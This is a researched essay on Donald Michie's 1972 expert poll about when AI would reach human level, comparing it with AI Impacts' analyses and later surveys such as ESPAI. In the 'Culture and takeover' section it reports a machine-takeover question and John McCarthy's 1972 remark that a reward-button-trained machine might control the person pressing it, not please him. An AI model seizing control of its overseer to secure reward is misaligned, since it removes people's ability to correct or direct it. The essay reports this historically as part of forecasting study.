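# AI Impacts' analysis of Donald Michie's 1972 poll on human-level AI

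## What did the 1972 poll ask, and what did the respondents answer?

The 1972 poll is the earliest known survey of experts on when machines will match human intelligence. Donald Michie, an artificial intelligence researcher at the University of Edinburgh, polled 67 British and American computer scientists and published the results in the journal *Nature* in February 1973. Their median answer was about forty or fifty years. Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, and knew of no other expert survey on the question until 2005. AI Impacts (2015), a research group that studies the future of AI, put a summary of the poll online. Grace (2015) used the poll in *Michie and overoptimism*, a post on the group's blog, to argue that computer scientists of the early 1970s were less optimistic than their reputation suggests. The poll's value as evidence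 depends on what Michie asked, whom he asked and what choices he gave them, but he published very little on any of these.

Michie had been a code breaker at Bletchley Park and then a geneticist, according to *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (Powell, 2023), a history that draws on his archived papers. By 1972 he directed Edinburgh's Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception, which he had founded five years earlier with the psychologist Richard Gregory and the chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins.

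*Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) appeared in *Nature* on 23 February 1973. Michie based it on lectures he had given at University College London the previous November, and most of its six pages cover technical work: programs that play checkers, a program that identifies organic compounds, and robots that push boxes between rooms. The poll takes up part of the last section. Michie introduced it by saying that nobody yet had an objective basis for predicting how fast machine intelligence would develop, so for the moment one could only record samples of subjective opinion.

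Michie had just given a partial opinion of his own. Earlier in the article, he listed seven abilities that a minimal intelligent system would need, including forming plans, recovering from errors and learning from past failures. He reported that each already existed in some experimental program, although the most important, drawing general rules from particular cases, was still the least understood. Complete systems "at the most primitive level" now seemed to him not very far off. He set aside the question of how long it would then take to raise such systems to near-human performance as a separate topic, and the poll is the closest the article comes to answering it.

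### The questionnaire

Michie described the 67 respondents as working "in, or close to" the machine intelligence field. His graph of their answers has four curves, each showing an estimated number of years. One is for the arrival of a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level", the question later writers care about. The others are for significant industrial spin-off, contributions from machine intelligence to the study of the brain, and contributions from brain studies to machine intelligence. His text gives no percentages for any of the four. He reported the answers to two further questions, on human culture and on the risk of a "takeover" by machines, only in words.

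The article does not make clear who devised or circulated the questions, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* page, last revised in December 2020, leaves open whether Michie ran the poll. Powell has since largely settled this. The Rockefeller Foundation's archive holds a questionnaire that Michie gave to the participants of a small conference he organised at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como, in June 1972. He handed out two copies, one for the first day and one for the last, presumably to see whether the discussion changed anyone's mind. Participants had to estimate, on a scale from five to fifty years, when there would be machines with "intelligence approximating that of adult humans" and when there would be "significant industrial spin-off". They also had to say whether human intellectual and cultural life would atrophy, improve or stay the same, and how large the risk of an ultimate "take-over"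 would be.

Powell treats the poll in *Nature* as the same survey, which Michie later distributed to the 67. This requires a small inference, because the archived document is the Serbelloni copy and Powell cites only the *Nature* article for the wider distribution. The inference looks safe, since the topics match one for one and much of the phrasing is the same, including "spin-off" and "atrophy".

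Michie wrote that the poll had been "taken last year". The article appeared in *Nature* in February 1973, so this would normally mean 1972. But the article grew out of lectures from November 1972, and if the phrase was copied from the lecture notes, it would mean 1971. Michie used a questionnaire in June 1972 and then sent it out more widely, which suggests the poll took place in the second half of 1972. This supports the usual date but doesn't quite prove it.

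Michie never explained how he chose the 67. Powell found that he invited mostly friends and fellow members of a tightly connected research community to Serbelloni. He may have drawn up the longer list in the same way, though no document shows it. Michie also had a stake in the subject. In 1972 the mathematician James Lighthill had submitted a government-backed review of British AI research that was especially critical of Michie's work, and Michie spent much of that year defending his field. It is hard to say whether this affected the answers, or in which direction. A researcher who wanted funding might have liked short estimates, but he could not dictate what people wrote down.

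The exact wording that the 67 respondents saw is also uncertain. "Approximating" adult intelligence is a looser standard than "exhibiting intelligence at adult human level", and neither phrase comes with a definition. A respondent could have had in mind a machine that reasons and converses like an educated adult, or one that can also find its way around a house. Michie thought the difference was large. Elsewhere in the article he argued that walking to the tobacconist and back is much harder for a machine than flying to the Moon and back, because something unexpected can happen at any point on the route. Respondents who agreed with him, and who took "adult human level" to include errands, had reason to give a later date than those who were thinking of examinations.

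### How many years?

The usable figures come from a table in a different publication, the conference paper *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973), which was mainly about a separate study. For that study, Firschein and his colleagues described a range of possible future AI products and asked experts when each would reach the prototype stage and the market. They used the Delphi method, a technique for pooling expert forecasts that the RAND Corporation had invented. Their survey is easy to confuse with Michie's because both date from 1972 or 1973 and both went to AI researchers. Stephen Coles, who wrote the 1973 paper with three others, also edited the bulletin of ACM SIGART, an American society for AI researchers. In its October 1972 issue, *SIGART Newsletter Number 36*, he announced plans for a Delphi questionnaire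 on the future of AI and asked for volunteers to help design it. Michie had handed out his finished questionnaire in Italy four months earlier.

AI Impacts says only that the table appears to report the same data as Michie's graph. Grace is more confident, saying that the 1973 paper mentions Michie's survey and that a separate entry for it in a database of AI predictions looks like an accidental duplicate. Muehlhauser also takes the table to be a more readable form of Michie's poll and reports the answers on human-level intelligence as follows.

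| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding. According to one sentence on the AI Impacts page, almost all participants expected human-level systems to take more than 20 years, which cannot be right if 27% answered 20 years or less. The next sentence accurately describes a rough three-way split between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years.

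The horizon of a forecast is the number of years between the date it is made and the date it names, so a forecast made in 1972 for 2022 has a horizon of 50 years. An average of the answers would not be useful here, because "more than 50" has no upper limit. Someone who meant 60 years and someone who meant 600 would have given the same answer, and none of the reported options was "never". The median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked by length, is unaffected by this as long as fewer than half the respondents chose "more than 50".

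Of the respondents, 27% chose 20 years or less and 59% chose 50 years or less, so the median answer was "50". Grace reads this as fifty years, which would put the median date at 2022.

Muehlhauser reads the "50" option as a range, anything from 20 to 50 years. The middle respondent is then (50 − 27) / 32, or about 72%, of the way through the group that chose it. If that group's estimates were spread evenly across the thirty years, the median would be 20 + 0.72 × 30, or about 42 years, which is 2014. If the estimates thinned out toward the far end, as they would if a step from 20 to 25 years felt as large as one from 40 to 50, the median would be about 39 years. Grace raises the possibility that some people with an estimate of 35 years rounded up. If everyone picked the nearest option, the "50" range would begin at 35, and the same arithmetic would give a median of about 46 years. On Muehlhauser's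 reading, the data show only that the median was more than 20 years and no more than 50.

Which reading is better depends on the form, which offered only five options by Grace's count. The table's "20 years or less" probably combines three of them, since the scale at Serbelloni began at five years. A scale with marked points invites people to choose the nearest mark, which favours the reading that gives 50 years. But an option labelled "more than 50" makes most sense if each lower option means "by this time". Respondents may well have read the options differently. The two readings give medians of 42 and 50 years, or 2014 and 2022, a modest difference next to the spread of the answers.

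There is also a discrepancy in the head count. Michie wrote of 67 scientists, and Grace counts 63 respondents without explaining the difference. The likeliest explanation is that four people skipped the question. Michie's own phrase about the takeover question, "of those replying", implies that not everyone answered everything. The percentages do not help much. Sixty-three answers split 17, 20 and 26 would give 27%, 32% and 41%, and sixty-seven split 18, 21 and 28 would give 27%, 31% and 42%, so each total misses the published figures by a single point. (Sixty answers, split 16, 19 and 25, would match them exactly.)

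A more important uncertainty is whether 67 is the number of people who received the survey or the number who answered it. Powell writes that Michie distributed it to 67 people, which would mean that nearly all of them answered, a remarkable response rate. Michie wrote that the poll was taken "among" 67, which could equally mean that 67 people answered out of a larger number he never gave. In that case, we can't know how many people ignored the survey, or whether they did so because they found the question silly.

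Muehlhauser adds that Michie does not seem to have asked how confident the respondents were. The poll therefore counts a scientist who was nearly certain of fifty years the same as one who picked fifty as the least bad guess. It could not have captured the view of John McCarthy, whom Michie knew well and who had organised the 1956 workshop where the field got its name. Seven weeks before the Serbelloni conference, McCarthy wrote to Michie from Stanford University (1972) to set out the position he would take there. He thought machines more intelligent than people in every way were probably possible, but that some fundamental discoveries had yet to be made, and that the time needed "may be five hundred years, but it may be only five years". Any option on Michie's form would have been consistent with this view, but none would have shown how uncertain McCarthy was.

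### Culture and takeover

Most respondents thought that success in machine intelligence would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to atrophy. The poll also asked about the risk of an ultimate takeover of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who replied, all of whom worked in or near the field, called the risk "negligible". Most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". Those seem to have been the only options, so a respondent who thought the risk was small but worth some attention would have had to choose between "negligible" and "substantial". Michie reported no period over which to judge the risk and no description of what a takeover would involve.

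The Serbelloni discussions suggest what they may have had in mind. The Rockefeller Foundation hosted ten men, nearly all of them AI or computing researchers from universities and industry. Powell quotes from an outline by one of them, Cordell Green of Stanford, which lists the loss of freedom as people hand decisions to machines, the loss of control over systems too complex to understand, "aids for political megalomaniacs", and cut-throat international competition in machine intelligence. Michie's article summarises part of the meeting and dwells on the second worry, that city dwellers might come to depend on computer networks that nobody could fully understand or control. His proposed remedies included procedures for auditing programs. The group signed a more reserved conclusion. They acknowledged that important social consequences were coming but held that machine intelligence needed more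 time to develop, and they committed nobody to any action.

In his letter, McCarthy was relaxed about most of this. He thought machines were unlikely to want freedom or power, since someone would have to take the trouble to program such motives into them, and he was content to leave policy until the technology was better understood. The exception was a system that improved itself in ways its builders did not understand, which he thought might be dangerous. A machine trained with a reward button, he wrote, "may find it easier" to control the person pressing it than to please him. He considered existing efforts of that kind too primitive to worry about, and he doubted that the conference would be worth anyone's time.

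I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Michie at Bletchley Park, made a bolder prediction. He believed that once a program could beat the world chess champion, a machine superior to people in all aspects of thought would be no more than five years away. Coles's newsletter reported his view from an article Michie had published in *New Scientist* in August 1972. The newsletter put the best chess programs at about 1500 on the American rating scale and Bobby Fischer, who had just played Boris Spassky for the world title, at 2824.

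## What did AI Impacts conclude from the poll, and does the argument hold?

Forecasts like Good's gave early AI researchers a reputation for optimism. In January 2015, AI Impacts used the 1972 poll to argue that most researchers at the time were more cautious. The poll is strong evidence against the idea that AI researchers have always expected human-level AI in about twenty years, but weaker evidence for the further claim that early researchers were no more optimistic than researchers today.

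*AI Researcher Katja Grace* (Kumar, 2016) describes AI Impacts as a project to ask when AI will be able to do almost anything a human can, what will happen then, and how to make it go well. The recommended grant was $49,310. Katja Grace, who led the work, was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. AI Impacts published its page on the poll on 9 January 2015 and a summary of all twelve timeline surveys it knew of on 10 January. Grace's post on Michie followed on 12 January.

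*A summary of AI surveys* (Grace, 2015) explains why AI Impacts studied old surveys. Critics often dismiss AI forecasts as inaccurate and biased, and Grace agreed that they probably are both. But she thought they would have to be very bad to be worth ignoring, because there was so little other evidence.

### Grace's argument

A computer scientist in 1972 had seen only about sixteen years of AI research fall short of human-level AI. Grace thought such a person might well be more hopeful than someone who had seen half a century of it. Yet the poll's median answer, which she took to be fifty years, was longer than the thirty to forty years typical of later surveys. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* ranks it third longest among eleven surveys, behind those of 2005 and 2006.

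Grace also pointed out that almost three quarters of the answers had not yet turned out wrong. That is true if "50" meant exactly fifty years. On Muehlhauser's reading, which puts the median at about 2014, roughly half the answers were already wrong when Grace wrote. The figure is also weak evidence of forecasting skill, because an answer of "more than 50 years" can be wrong only if human-level AI arrives within 50 years. Grace used the figure to show how far ahead the respondents were looking, which is reasonable.

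She then considered whether Michie's 63 respondents might have been outliers. The largest collection of public forecasts had only eleven other predictions from before 1980, so she argued that if everyone else disagreed with the poll, they would be the outliers. She allowed that researchers may have been extremely optimistic in the very early days, but concluded that they soon moved to something like contemporary views, rather than predicting "twenty years" every year after the 1956 Dartmouth workshop.

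Grace herself raised the main objection, that some people with an estimate of 35 years may have rounded up to fifty. For the true median to be 35 years or less, nearly three quarters of the people who chose "50" (23 of their 32 percentage points) must have meant 35 or less. People picking the nearest option would have chosen "20" for most such estimates, so this is possible only if respondents read "50" as "within 50 years" and their estimates also bunched toward the low end. The claim about "twenty years" is even safer, since 73% of respondents chose an option longer than 20 years.

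The comparison with later surveys has a different weakness. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* warns that several of the groups surveyed probably include too many people who expect human-level AI soon. Some surveys polled attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), who work on human-level AI directly, and Muehlhauser found only one survey whose participants were mostly AI scientists chosen by an objective standard. If the modern samples contain too many optimists, the 1972 respondents will look cautious by comparison even if the views of AI researchers as a whole have not changed.

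The number of respondents is also less decisive than it looks. All 63 filled in the same form in the same year, so they shared its wording, its options and the mood of the time. Their answers are far better evidence of opinion in 1972 than eleven scattered remarks, but they are not evidence of opinion in 1960 or 1985.

### The public predictions

The eleven other predictions came from a dataset commissioned by MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature from 1950 onward and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave some date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Kaj Sotala, of MIRI, analysed them. According to *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the median expert's where an entry pooled several experts' opinions.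 Each entry for Michie's poll therefore counted as one prediction, with the same weight as a remark by one journalist, and the poll counted twice because it had a duplicate entry under Firschein and Coles.

AI Impacts cleaned the dataset and published its rules for doing so in May 2015, in *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. It removed all survey results because it considered a survey median and one person's public statement to be different kinds of evidence. It also removed duplicates, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and entries that did not seem to be about general AI. After these removals and a few additions, the dataset went from 95 predictions to 65.

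Some entries were removed because of how the original compilers had collected them. One group had apparently been asked whether AI would come within 70 years, much later, or never. The dataset recorded the "within 70 years" answers as predictions of 70 years and left the others out. This method would have produced forecasts of 70 years whatever the group believed.

In January, Grace had counted eleven predictions from before 1980 besides the poll, but the later pages give six. AI Impacts doesn't explain the difference, but its rules probably account for it. For instance, I. J. Good published forecasts in 1959, 1962, 1965 and 1970, and at most two could count under the ten-year rule. AI Impacts may also have left out statements of the form "not before 2000", because it was counting only people who had named a year by which human-level AI was more likely than not.

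All six predictions had horizons shorter than 30 years, the median for the whole dataset. A prediction drawn at random has a one-in-two chance of falling below the median, so the chance that six independent ones all do is (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. AI Impacts reports this as 1.6%, and on another page as "less than 2%". The group concluded that public predictions before 1980 really were more optimistic than later ones.

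The conclusion is plausible, but the six predictions were hardly independent. Muehlhauser sorted the cleaned dataset and found that the earliest AI scientists had made five of its forecasts, all before 1971. These people knew one another's views. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, predicted in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and said he believed Herbert Simon and Simon's colleagues agreed. If the six predictions amounted to three independent opinions, the chance would be 1 in 8, which is not remarkable.

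Early public statements about human-level AI look optimistic, but Michie's early poll does not. AI Impacts explains the difference by arguing that optimists speak up more. *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* imagines ten people who each write a book about the year 2050 and each expect human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the rest have no reason to, so anyone collecting predictions from the books will find only the early ones. A questionnaire avoids this bias by asking everyone the same question and giving doubters an answer to choose. In Michie's poll, 42% chose "more than 50" years.

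Optimists about a field tend to join it, and a questionnaire can't correct for that. Michie polled people in or close to machine intelligence, who presumably thought better of its prospects than other computer scientists did. This doesn't weaken Grace's argument, which is about the field itself, and if anything it makes the long timelines in the poll more striking.

When AI Impacts compared modern surveys with public statements from similar people, the surveys gave dates at most about a decade later. The six early statements all gave dates less than 30 years away, and the poll's median was 42 or 50 years, so the gap is at least 12 years and perhaps more than 20. A bias as large as the modern one would explain much of this gap but probably not all of it. The rest could come from the poll's coarse answer options, a stronger bias in the 1960s, or a real change of mind before 1972.

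### What failed forecasts can show

Armstrong and Sotala had drawn a more pessimistic conclusion from the original dataset. Fifteen of its predictions had already failed, and a graph of their horizons had what Armstrong and Sotala called an "uncanny similarity" to the graphs for the whole dataset. They inferred that recent predictions probably suffer from the same biases and errors as the old ones.

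AI Impacts objected that a forecast can fail only once its date has passed, so the failures known at any moment include too many short forecasts. In its example, people always divide their forecasts equally between 10, 20 and 30 years. Suppose ten new people chose each horizon in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000. At the end of 2010 there is still no human-level AI, and the forecasts stand as follows.

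| Year of forecast | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | failed | failed | failed |
| 1990 | failed | failed | open |
| 2000 | failed | open | open |

Of the 60 failures, 30 are ten-year forecasts, 20 are twenty-year forecasts and 10 are thirty-year forecasts, a ratio of 3:2:1. Yet the forecasters split evenly among the three horizons every time. If the forecasters of 2010 also split evenly, the failures will have a different mix of horizons from the full collection. For the two to match, the 2010 forecasters would have to favor short horizons. Ninety new forecasters would produce a match if 60 said ten years, 30 said twenty and none said thirty.

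If failed forecasts resemble all forecasts, the natural inference is that new forecasters behave differently from old ones, the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala concluded. This problem would disappear if the old and new forecasts were a century apart, because nearly all the old ones would have come due. But in the MIRI dataset, the typical horizon and the typical gap between predictions were both about twenty years.

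The objection is right, but it doesn't show that modern forecasts are reliable. Fifteen failed predictions are too few for a resemblance judged by eye to establish much either way. AI Impacts also compared predictions made before and after 2000 and found that their horizons were similar. The shares of the two groups differed by no more than about 15 percentage points at any horizon, a gap that could easily be due to chance. AI Impacts accepted that if the earlier methods were unsuccessful, this similarity is some evidence against current ones. Armstrong and Sotala may therefore have been right to distrust new forecasts, even though the fifteen failures could not establish this.

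The same selection effect applies to the poll. Twenty years after Michie's questionnaire, only the predictions of 20 years or less had failed. A historian who looked only at those failures would have concluded that AI researchers in 1972 expected success within 20 years, even though almost three quarters of them did not.

Another of Armstrong and Sotala's findings also fed the idea that AI is always twenty years away. They reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, and that non-experts showed nearly the same pattern. In May 2016, AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traced this comparison to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Predictions by Good, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and others appeared in both groups. Armstrong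 and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column, and Armstrong counted the predictions again by profession. AGI researchers put AI 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions. Other AI researchers did so in 27% of theirs, and put it more than 75 years away in another 23%.

### The famous predictions

Some early AI researchers were optimistic, though some of the best-known evidence cited against them is poor. Muehlhauser checked the original sources and placed the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, but found that writers commonly exaggerate how much hype there was.

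Muehlhauser's main examples are Simon and Minsky. Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1960 that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, including operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that he meant human-level AI.

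This defence only partly works. Comparative advantage is an economist's term for the work at which someone is least outmatched, and people can have it even when machines do every job better. It therefore doesn't soften Simon's forecast about what machines would be able to do. Three years before that forecast, he had also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

The most extravagant quotation is much less reliable. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that the robot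 Shakey could travel about the Moon for months, when it could barely manage a straight corridor. Armstrong and Sotala nevertheless cite the article as their example of someone who thought AI was just around the corner. Even if he never said it, Minsky was an optimist, since he wrote in 1967 that the problem of artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

Darrach added that other researchers found Minsky's timetable wishful and that "give us 15 years" was a common reply. Michie's poll, taken about two years later, is better evidence of how common that view was than any denial. If fifteen years had been a common view across the field, more than 27% of the respondents should have answered 20 years or less, unless opinion had shifted very quickly. Darrach more likely spoke mainly to enthusiasts or wrote down what suited him.

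There were also sceptics early on. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a participant at Dartmouth, wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines outsmarting people and taking over was a long way off, if it ever came. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM computer, properly programmed, could read print faster than a person. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI publications said nothing about how fast the field would advance, and suggests that doubters may have had less reason to write about it.

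If he is right, the poll recorded a majority that had been cautious all along. But some prominent people did change their minds. In 1962 Good guessed that a machine able to take over the most difficult problems of science would arrive in 1978, 16 years away. By 1970 he was predicting an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, for about 1994, give or take ten years. McCarthy is said to have founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. The earliest statement Muehlhauser could find of McCarthy's "five to 500 years" estimate dates from 1977, but McCarthy had already given Michie the same range in April 1972. Michie asked his question only once, near the end of the hype, so the poll can't show whether researchers had become more cautious or the cautious ones had previously kept quiet.

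Grace's phrase "something like contemporary views" also does not reflect a long gap in the data. Muehlhauser found only three individual predictions of human-level AI in the dataset between 1971 and 1992, all extrapolated from trends in computer power, and no known survey fills the gap.

In *Update on all the AI predictions*, Grace (2015) called the complaint that AI researchers have always been over-optimistic a weak one, but she also had little trust in their forecasts. She suspected most forecasters had reported a gut reaction. She also thought "human-level AI" meant very different things to different people, from a near-perfect replica of a person to software that can undercut a worker's wages.

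## How does the poll compare with later expert surveys?

Most later surveys put human-level AI closer to their own time than the 1972 poll did. But the answers depend so much on the surveys' wording that any comparison is rough. In 2023, researchers from a single sample gave dates 69 years apart for two questions with nearly the same meaning. Measured in years from each survey, the median answer in Michie's poll (42 or 50 years) falls between those two forecasts.

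AI Impacts knew of 20 surveys on the timing of human-level AI by January 2024. The first after Michie's was in 2005. It had only 26 respondents, few of whom worked in AI, and their median estimate was 2085.

The later poll closest in format to Michie's was taken in 2006 at AI@50, a Dartmouth College conference held fifty years after the original workshop. The audience chose from a short list of time spans. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives some of the results, obtained from the organisers. Of 123 people, 23 (19%) expected machines to simulate every aspect of human intelligence within 50 years, 50 said it would take longer, and 50 said it would never happen. In 1972, 59% had chosen 50 years or less. The "never" option explains some of the difference, since Michie's form seems to have lacked one. But even without the people who chose it, only 23 of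 the remaining 73 (32%) expected success within 50 years. The 2006 poll shows that a later group with similar options could be much more sceptical than Michie's. It doesn't prove that the field had grown more doubtful, because the audience included graduate students and a few theoreticians, and "every aspect" is a demanding standard.

### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, philosophers at Oxford, thought Michie's poll was of great historical interest and read the values off his graph. They give 0 for five years, 1 for ten, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. They label these values as percentages, but the total is 62, close to the 63 respondents Grace had counted, so the values are almost certainly head counts. The values also show that "20 years or less" combines three options, and that nearly everyone in that group chose twenty.

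Müller and Bostrom wanted a new survey because the earlier ones had small samples of specific groups. In 2012 and 2013 they sent a questionnaire to 549 people in four groups and received 170 replies (31%). Replies came from 72 of 111 attendees of two Oxford conferences on AGI (65%), 43 of 88 attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI (49%), 29 of the 100 people on a list of the most-cited AI authors, and 26 of about 250 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence (10%). Müller and Bostrom thought the response rates reflected the fact that they had organised or hosted the conferences.

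The questionnaire defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine able to do most human jobs "at least as well as a typical human". Respondents gave the years by which they thought such a machine had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, or ticked "never". The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

The AGI attendees strongly influenced the middle date because they gave 42% of the answers. Their own median for a 50% chance was 2040, compared with 2048 among the philosophy conference's attendees and 2050 in both of the other groups. The most-cited authors are probably the best group to compare with Michie's respondents, since most of them did technical work in AI. Their median of 2050 was 37 years away at the time, not far from the shorter reading of Michie's median. The medians leave out people who ticked "never" (seven for the 50% question), who would presumably have chosen "more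 than 50" on Michie's form.

Some sceptics refused to take part. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 non-respondents to find out whether their views differed, but only three answered.

### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

For the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), AI Impacts and its collaborators wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at specific conferences, rather than choosing experts themselves. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, conducted in 2016. The researchers contacted 1,634 authors from the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) responded.

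The team based its definition on Müller and Bostrom's but made it stricter. In ESPAI, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A machine that did most jobs as well as a typical person would meet the older definition but not the new one if people were still better or cheaper at a single task. Most respondents received the HLMI question, and their combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years (by 2061).

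AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeated the exercise with about 4,271 authors. Of these, 738 (17%) responded, and 461 answered the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The forecast chance of HLMI reached 50% after 36.6 years. AI Impacts' original page gives this date as 2059, and the later journal article gives 2060.

In October 2023 the survey expanded to six publication venues and paid respondents $50 each. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, a 15% response rate. The full analysis, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. It gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and 50% by 2047, based on 1,714 answers. The new venues don't explain the earlier date, because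 authors from the original two conferences answered much like everyone else.

The table compares these results with Michie's. Brackets show the number who answered the timing question, where that number is known and differs from the total. For ESPAI, the "median date" is the year in which the combined forecast reaches 50%.

| Year | Respondents | Response rate | Definition | Type of answer | Median date | Horizon |
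|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 67 (about 63) | Unknown | "Intelligence at adult human level" | One of five options | 2014 or 2022 | 42 or 50 years |
| 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | Most professions, as well as a typical human | Years for set probabilities | 2040 | 27–28 years |
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply | Probabilities and years, combined | 2061 | 45 years |
| 2022 | 738 (461) | 17% | HLMI | Same as 2016 | 2059 or 2060 | 37 years |
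| 2023 | 2,778 (1,714) | 15% | HLMI | Same as 2016 | 2047 | 24 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 (774) | 15% | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | Same as 2016 | 2116 | 93 years |

In the 2023 ESPAI, the median respondent gave a 5% or 10% chance, depending on the question's wording, that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. About half of those who answered Michie's takeover question called the risk "negligible", but nobody knows what probability they meant.

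### One number or a probability curve

Michie's respondents each chose one number of years, but an ESPAI respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three pairs to show how the probability rises over time. They then average the curves year by year and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. That year may differ from the median respondent's 50% date.

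One rough way to compare the 1972 answers with later ones is to treat each respondent as certain of the date they chose, so that their probability jumps from zero to 100% in that year. The average probability is then the share of respondents whose dates have passed, which is 27% after 20 years and 59% after 50. In 2023, the people who gave probabilities for HLMI averaged 35% for 20 years and 55% for 40 years, according to *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the survey that AI Impacts published. Those who gave probabilities for the automation of every occupation averaged 12% for 20 years and only 25% for 50.

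On this conversion, the 1972 poll looks similar to the HLMI forecast and far more optimistic than the forecast for occupations. Michie's respondents were surely less certain than the conversion assumes. But even if they gave only even odds by their chosen dates, and those who chose "more than 50" gave no chance within 50 years, the average for 50 years would still be 0.59 × 50%, or about 30%. That is above the 25% for occupations in 2023.

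ESPAI also words its probability questions in two ways. In the fixed-probabilities form, respondents give the number of years until the chance of an event reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years form, they give the chance that it happens within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. Both forms cover the same probability curve, so a consistent person would give matching answers. Each respondent sees only one form, but because the groups are random, their answers should agree on average.

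In the 2023 data that Adamczewski presents, forecasts depended on how the question was asked. Those asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median answer of 20 years. The other half of the sample, asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years, gave a median of 30%. The combined forecasts reach 50% after 17 years when the question fixes probabilities and after 34 years when it fixes years. Pooling the two gives the published figure of 24 years. Grace and colleagues found a similar effect in 2016 and wrote that earlier research gave no clear guidance on which form of question is more accurate.

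Michie asked for a number of years, so the fixed-probabilities form is the closer match. Its median of 20 years for HLMI is less than half of Michie's figure of 42 or 50 years, which supports Grace's 2015 argument that the early researchers were relatively cautious. But the same form's median for automating every occupation was 70 years, which is longer than Michie's figure and weighs against that argument.

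### Tasks and occupations

Some ESPAI respondents are asked about "full automation of labor" instead of HLMI. Full automation arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Like HLMI, it is defined by what is feasible, not what employers adopt. An occupation is made up of tasks, or is itself a complex task, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet in 2023 the combined forecast was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than sixty years in all three surveys and don't know the cause.

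The surrounding questions may contribute to the difference between the occupation and HLMI forecasts. Before answering the occupation question, respondents forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than someone thinking about tasks in general. Also, only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

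Michie's wording mentions neither tasks nor jobs, and it doesn't require machines to be cheaper than people. It is less demanding than either ESPAI definition, so other things being equal, respondents should give earlier dates for it. Yet the poll's horizon was longer than the HLMI horizon in 2022 and 2023, and about the same as in 2016. This also favours Grace's argument, but we can't correct the numbers for the difference in definitions, because respondents can put two nearly equivalent events 69 years apart, which makes a definition's strictness a poor guide to the dates they will give.

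### Who answered

ESPAI's sampling method is public, whereas Michie never explained how he found his 67 scientists. The populations also differ in nationality. Michie polled British and American researchers, but machine learning conferences draw authors from all over the world. When Grace and colleagues grouped the 2016 respondents by where they had studied as undergraduates, the forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI was 30 years for Asia and 74 years for North America, with Europe in between.

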